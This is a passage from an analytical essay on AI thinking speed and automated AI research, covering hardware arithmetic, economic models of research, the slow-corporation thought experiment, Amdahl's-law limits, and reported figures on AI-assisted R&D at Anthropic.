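Someone can therefore choose a ratio to support almost any conclusion, from a chip that is 20 million times faster to one that is 35 times worse. The estimates of the brain's arithmetic are the least certain. At the low end of Carlsmith's range, one H100 might equal a hundred brains and be about three times as efficient as the brain. At the high end, it might equal a hundredth of a brain and be about 3,500 times less efficient.

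Only the row for words measures a finished product, and its value depends heavily on the service. At a standard 50 tokens a second, a model writes about 14 times as fast as a person speaks. The Taalas chip runs Llama 3.1 8B at almost 5,000 times the speed of speech, but that doesn't mean the model thinks 5,000 times faster than a person about a problem it can't solve.

### What a 10,000-fold speed-up would take

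Physics does not appear to rule out a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person, and Gwern likewise says that no law of nature limits thought to human speed. At 10,000 times the speed, a neural delay of 5 ms becomes half a microsecond, which is long enough for light to travel 150 metres. The analogue circuits of BrainScaleS-1 already run small networks at this speed. These arguments do not show that anyone knows what such a machine would have to compute.

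The price of faster thinking looks modest if arithmetic is the only expense. If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster would need 10,000 H100s, which draw 7 megawatts. At $2 an hour per chip, the rent is $20,000 an hour. The machine would do 10,000 hours of thinking in each hour, so an hour of thought would cost $2, the same as on one chip at human speed.

The same machine needs many more chips if it has to read its synapses from memory. Suppose the program stores one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses. In half a microsecond, an H100 can read only about 1.7 megabytes from its main memory, so reading every synapse at every step would take some 60 million chips. At Lennie's average firing rate, fewer than one neuron in a thousand fires in any 5 ms, so a program that reads only the synapses of neurons that have just fired would need about 50,000. But these synapses are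 scattered through memory, and GPUs read scattered data much more slowly than this calculation assumes.

The chips would also have to exchange spikes quickly enough. As with BrainScaleS, messages between chips would be fast enough to link the two halves of the brain but too slow to link neighbouring neurons, so a designer would have to keep closely connected neurons on the same chip as far as possible. The claim about modern hardware is therefore plausible for transistors that factories can already make, but not for the GPUs and networks that data centres already have.

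### Speed on the same task

Erdil accepts that AI systems can think faster than people, but denies that they are anything like ten million times faster. Max H points out that even 50 tokens a second is about five lines of code a second, or 18,000 an hour, which is easily 100 times what an average developer writes. He adds that the models of the time could mostly write only routine code.

A fairer test compares how long machines and humans take on tasks both can do. One commenter who applies this test estimates that language models are 10 to 100 times faster. Another expects that an AI able to found and run a company will eventually do all the thinking involved 10 to 100 times faster than a good human founder, though perhaps not for decades. This is his own judgement, and he agrees with Erdil that dividing clock rates by firing rates is the wrong way to estimate the speedup.

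The advantage also depends on the task. Erdil estimates that a computer multiplies 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times faster than a person, but that a language model writes only about 20 times faster. Chess programs show that a machine can be slower than people at something it does well. According to Erdil, a program on an ordinary computer in 1997 could match the best human players only if it had far more time than they did. IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at normal speed. The computer's components were already millions of times faster than neurons, but its method needed far more steps.

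Fast components let a machine use a method that takes more steps. A person who solves a problem in a minute has time for at most 12,000 dependent neural steps of 5 ms each. A model with the depth of Gemma 3 27B that writes 10,000 tokens on the same problem performs up to 117 million dependent steps, almost 10,000 times as many. At 50 tokens a second, it takes 200 seconds and finishes after the person, although it performs steps about 3,000 times faster. If the model learned to reach the same answer in 1,000 tokens, it would finish in 20 seconds on the same chips.

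## From faster thinking to faster research

Even if machines think many times faster than people, research may not speed up by the same factor. A developer can also use its chips to run many AI researchers at ordinary speed, but economic models of research predict less progress from adding researchers than from making them faster.

### More researchers or faster ones

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers learn to train an equally capable model with half as much computing. In simplified form, the model is

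progress per year = (number of researchers)^λ × (effect of earlier discoveries)

The second factor accounts for whether earlier discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers repeat one another's work or have to wait for one another's results. Teams of AI agents have the same problems when a task doesn't divide well.

| λ | Progress with ten times as many researchers | Researchers needed for ten times the progress |
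|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 times | about 2,150 times as many |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 100 times as many |
| 0.7 | 5.0 times | 27 times as many |

By contrast, if every researcher thinks, reads and communicates ten times as fast, the group does ten years of work in one year, including the duplication and waiting. Progress is therefore up to ten times as fast, whatever λ is, provided nothing else holds the researchers back.

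However, a fixed budget pays for fewer fast agents. OpenAI's fast mode for GPT-6 Astra costs double the standard price per token and is up to 2.5 times as fast. An agent at full speed therefore costs five times as much per hour, so the same budget pays for a fifth as many. This smaller, faster group makes about 12 per cent more progress if λ is 0.5, but about 19 per cent less if λ is 0.7.

### The slow corporation

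*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) uses three imaginary companies to examine how much automation would speed up AI research. The last row of the table follows from its figures.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | the median at a leading AI company | like a leading company after rapid hiring | the world's 100 best |
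| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| H100s per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers do 50 years of work in one calendar year. It has 10 million H100s, but one year of their computing is spread over 50 years of work, so the table lists 200,000.

Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp multiplies working time by 50 again and adds even more staff, so he expects it to speed up progress at least tenfold, and his best guess is twentyfold. The comparison is meant to challenge people who think SlowCorp would be badly handicapped but AutomatedCorp would gain little. They have to explain why returns to faster and better researchers should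 run out at about the level of today's companies.

These guesses already allow for a severe shortage of computing. Greenblatt and Lifland chose staff numbers that fit a λ of 0.7 for the first step and 0.3 for the second, so each change in staff multiplies progress by about 3. Combined with the 50-fold change in time, each step would multiply progress by more than 150, before counting the researchers' greater ability. The guesses of 10 and 20 are much lower because total computing stays the same.

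Most of the gain in this scenario comes from speed. By Greenblatt and Lifland's figures, the chips that run 200,000 researchers at 50 times human speed could instead run 10 million at human speed. With a λ of 0.3, those 10 million would make about 10 times as much progress as NormalCorp's 4,000, while the faster group would make more than 150 times as much. Both estimates again ignore ability and the shortage of computing. The factor of 50 includes a factor of 3 for working day and night and an allowance for better coordination. The scenario therefore assumes that the researchers think at most about 17 times as fast as a person, far less than the 10,000-fold claim.

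The two steps may not be similar enough for the argument to work. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the wheat crop, but a hundred times the usual water adds little. AI companies may likewise balance staff and chips so that losing researchers would hurt much more than gaining them would help. Greenblatt doubts this because computing for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, and has remained useful throughout. But researchers had 12 years to adapt their methods. SlowCorp's staff would suddenly have 625,000 chips each and a week to use them, so some of its handicap comes from lack of preparation, and that part is little evidence of how much automation would help.

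### Experiments that take as long as before

An AI researcher often has to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and the training takes as long however fast the researcher thinks. During a three-month training run, a researcher who thinks at 50 times human speed could do as much thinking as a person does in 12.5 years.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 60 spent thinking and programming and 40 spent waiting for experiments. A researcher who thinks and programs 50 times as fast does the first part in 1.2 days and finishes the project in 41.2 days, which is 2.4 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, even a researcher who thinks and programs 10,000 times as fast finishes only 2.5 times as fast, because the wait for experiments still takes 40 days. The researcher could start other projects while waiting, but these would compete for the same chips.

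Fast researchers can also use the extra thinking time to choose better experiments. If five times as much thought made three-quarters of the experiments unnecessary, the project would need 300 days of thought and 10 of waiting. A person would then take 310 days instead of 100, but a researcher thinking 50 times as fast would need only 6 days of thought and finish in 16 days, 6.25 times as fast as the original project. Amdahl's law still applies, but researchers can reduce the waiting that limits the speedup.

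The potential saving depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argues that the scarce resource is experiments near the size of the largest models, which need more compute as those models grow. At 40 per cent utilisation, the 8 million H100s that AutomatedCorp does not use to run its researchers could complete about ten training runs of 10²⁸ FLOP a year, or 10,000 runs of 10²⁵. One reply suggests aiming for the smaller size and accepting an estimated loss of a little over four years of algorithmic progress. The commenter considers this plausible but doubts that experiments on models the size of GPT-2, from 2019, could have led to later advances such as tool use and reasoning models. Models that small may have been too weak for the experiments to show anything.

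Evidence on whether AI systems choose experiments well is mixed. Anthropic compared Claude's suggestions with human researchers' decisions at difficult points in real projects. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study in which agents carried out open-ended research. The agents' engineering was better than most of the researchers expected, but a reviewer called their experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". Choosing a good next step within a human project is easier than planning a whole project, which may explain the difference.

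The value of faster labour also depends on how far thought can replace experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares three estimates of how much faster human work would have to become to double the overall rate of AI progress. The last two columns of the table extend each estimate using Amdahl's law, which assumes that thought cannot replace experiments at all, and a power law, which assumes that it can always replace some of them.

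| Estimate | Labour speed-up that doubles progress | Limit under Amdahl's law | Progress with 50-fold labour under a power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | about 5 | 2.7 times | 5.4 times |
| AI Futures Project's model | about 8 | 2.3 times | 3.7 times |
| Anthropic, as Redwood Research reads it | about 40 | 2.05 times | 2.1 times |

The three estimates differ little at very high speeds under Amdahl's law, but under the power law, Redwood Research's estimate gives more than 2.5 times as much progress as Anthropic's.

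Research outside computing often depends even more on physical work. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* notes that much research may need equipment and laboratories as well as researchers. A biologist who could plan an experiment in a second, for example, would still have to wait for the cells to grow.

### Whether acceleration can sustain itself

Better AI could speed up the research that produces the next AI. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in human staff, computing or other outside inputs. In their model this happens when

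(return to research) × (research gained from better AI) × (better AI gained from efficiency) > 1

They set the first term at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The third term is about 6.5 on this scale, so a tenfold increase in either training computation or efficiency adds about 15 points. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each additional point raises research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

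Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real gain has been about 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for programmers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, which over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but the gain per point has probably been rising.

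The comparison with the threshold is sensitive to its assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would roughly double the first term and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the estimated gain. But a fourfold gain in human work raises total research effort by less than fourfold if experiments don't speed up too. In one study they cite, salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If that share measures labour's contribution, the fourfold gain raises research effort by only about 60 per cent, or 3 per cent per point.

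The calculation also doesn't distinguish between faster researchers and more researchers. It derives the return to research from years when companies mainly added people and chips. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed of the whole research process has the same effect as quadrupling all those inputs. An increase in overall speed of about 8 per cent per point would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But AI has mostly sped up programming and other office work, which doesn't speed up the whole process by the same factor.

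Two of the researchers behind the paper call its calibration very loose in a note published by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems. They find no overwhelming evidence for any single bottleneck and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar model and concludes that feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that progress can also be rapid without such feedback. The current pace alone therefore cannot show whether feedback has become self-amplifying.

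Speed and numbers may both stop helping if AI can make only some kinds of discovery. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. If the robot reaches only the low branches, a faster robot or a second one clears them sooner, but people still pick the rest at their own pace.

### Measurements at Anthropic

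Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI's role in its own research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Claude "led" 26 per cent of AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured. These figures are self-reported and measure how much work agents do, not how fast research advances.

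According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic also said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Even a very large number of agents could produce a gain this small. For example, if 30,000 agents, each as good as a person, joined 3,000 human researchers, the workforce would be 11 times as large, and progress would rise 3.3-fold with a λ of 0.5 but only twofold with a λ of 0.3. A gain of less than twofold could mean that agents are worse than human researchers, that λ is low, or that experiments hold back both agents and humans.

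Output figures can exaggerate gains in productivity. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers delivered eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain. If people still have to read all the code, for example, they may become the slowest part of the process.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes METR's outside assessment of Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It was confident that growth in training computation did not explain the change, and it attributed much of the acceleration to AI. This is consistent with Anthropic's August statement, because METR compared progress with the year before, while Anthropic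 compared it with what the company would have achieved without AI.

METR warned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program can grade, or might look larger than it is because Anthropic had understated its earlier progress. Anthropic also removed details from the published report. In a response quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepts that removing those details makes METR's work harder to check. He agrees that AI is speeding up research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

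An Anthropic experiment from April 2026 shows why such results are weak evidence on whether speed or numbers matter more. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine agents working in parallel on an AI safety problem closed 97 per cent of a gap in performance, while two people closed 23 per cent in a week. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, or about 89 hours each. If the two people worked 40-hour weeks, they spent 80 hours between them, a tenth of the agents' total. The result does not show whether the agents did better because of their number, their speed or their ability.

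A direct test would vary speed and numbers separately. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing for experiments, using AI agents instead of people to reduce the cost. Developers can already run the same model at different speeds, so they could also give one team many slow agents and another a few fast ones, then compare the teams' progress after a month. Both teams would have the same total number of tokens and the same chips for experiments.
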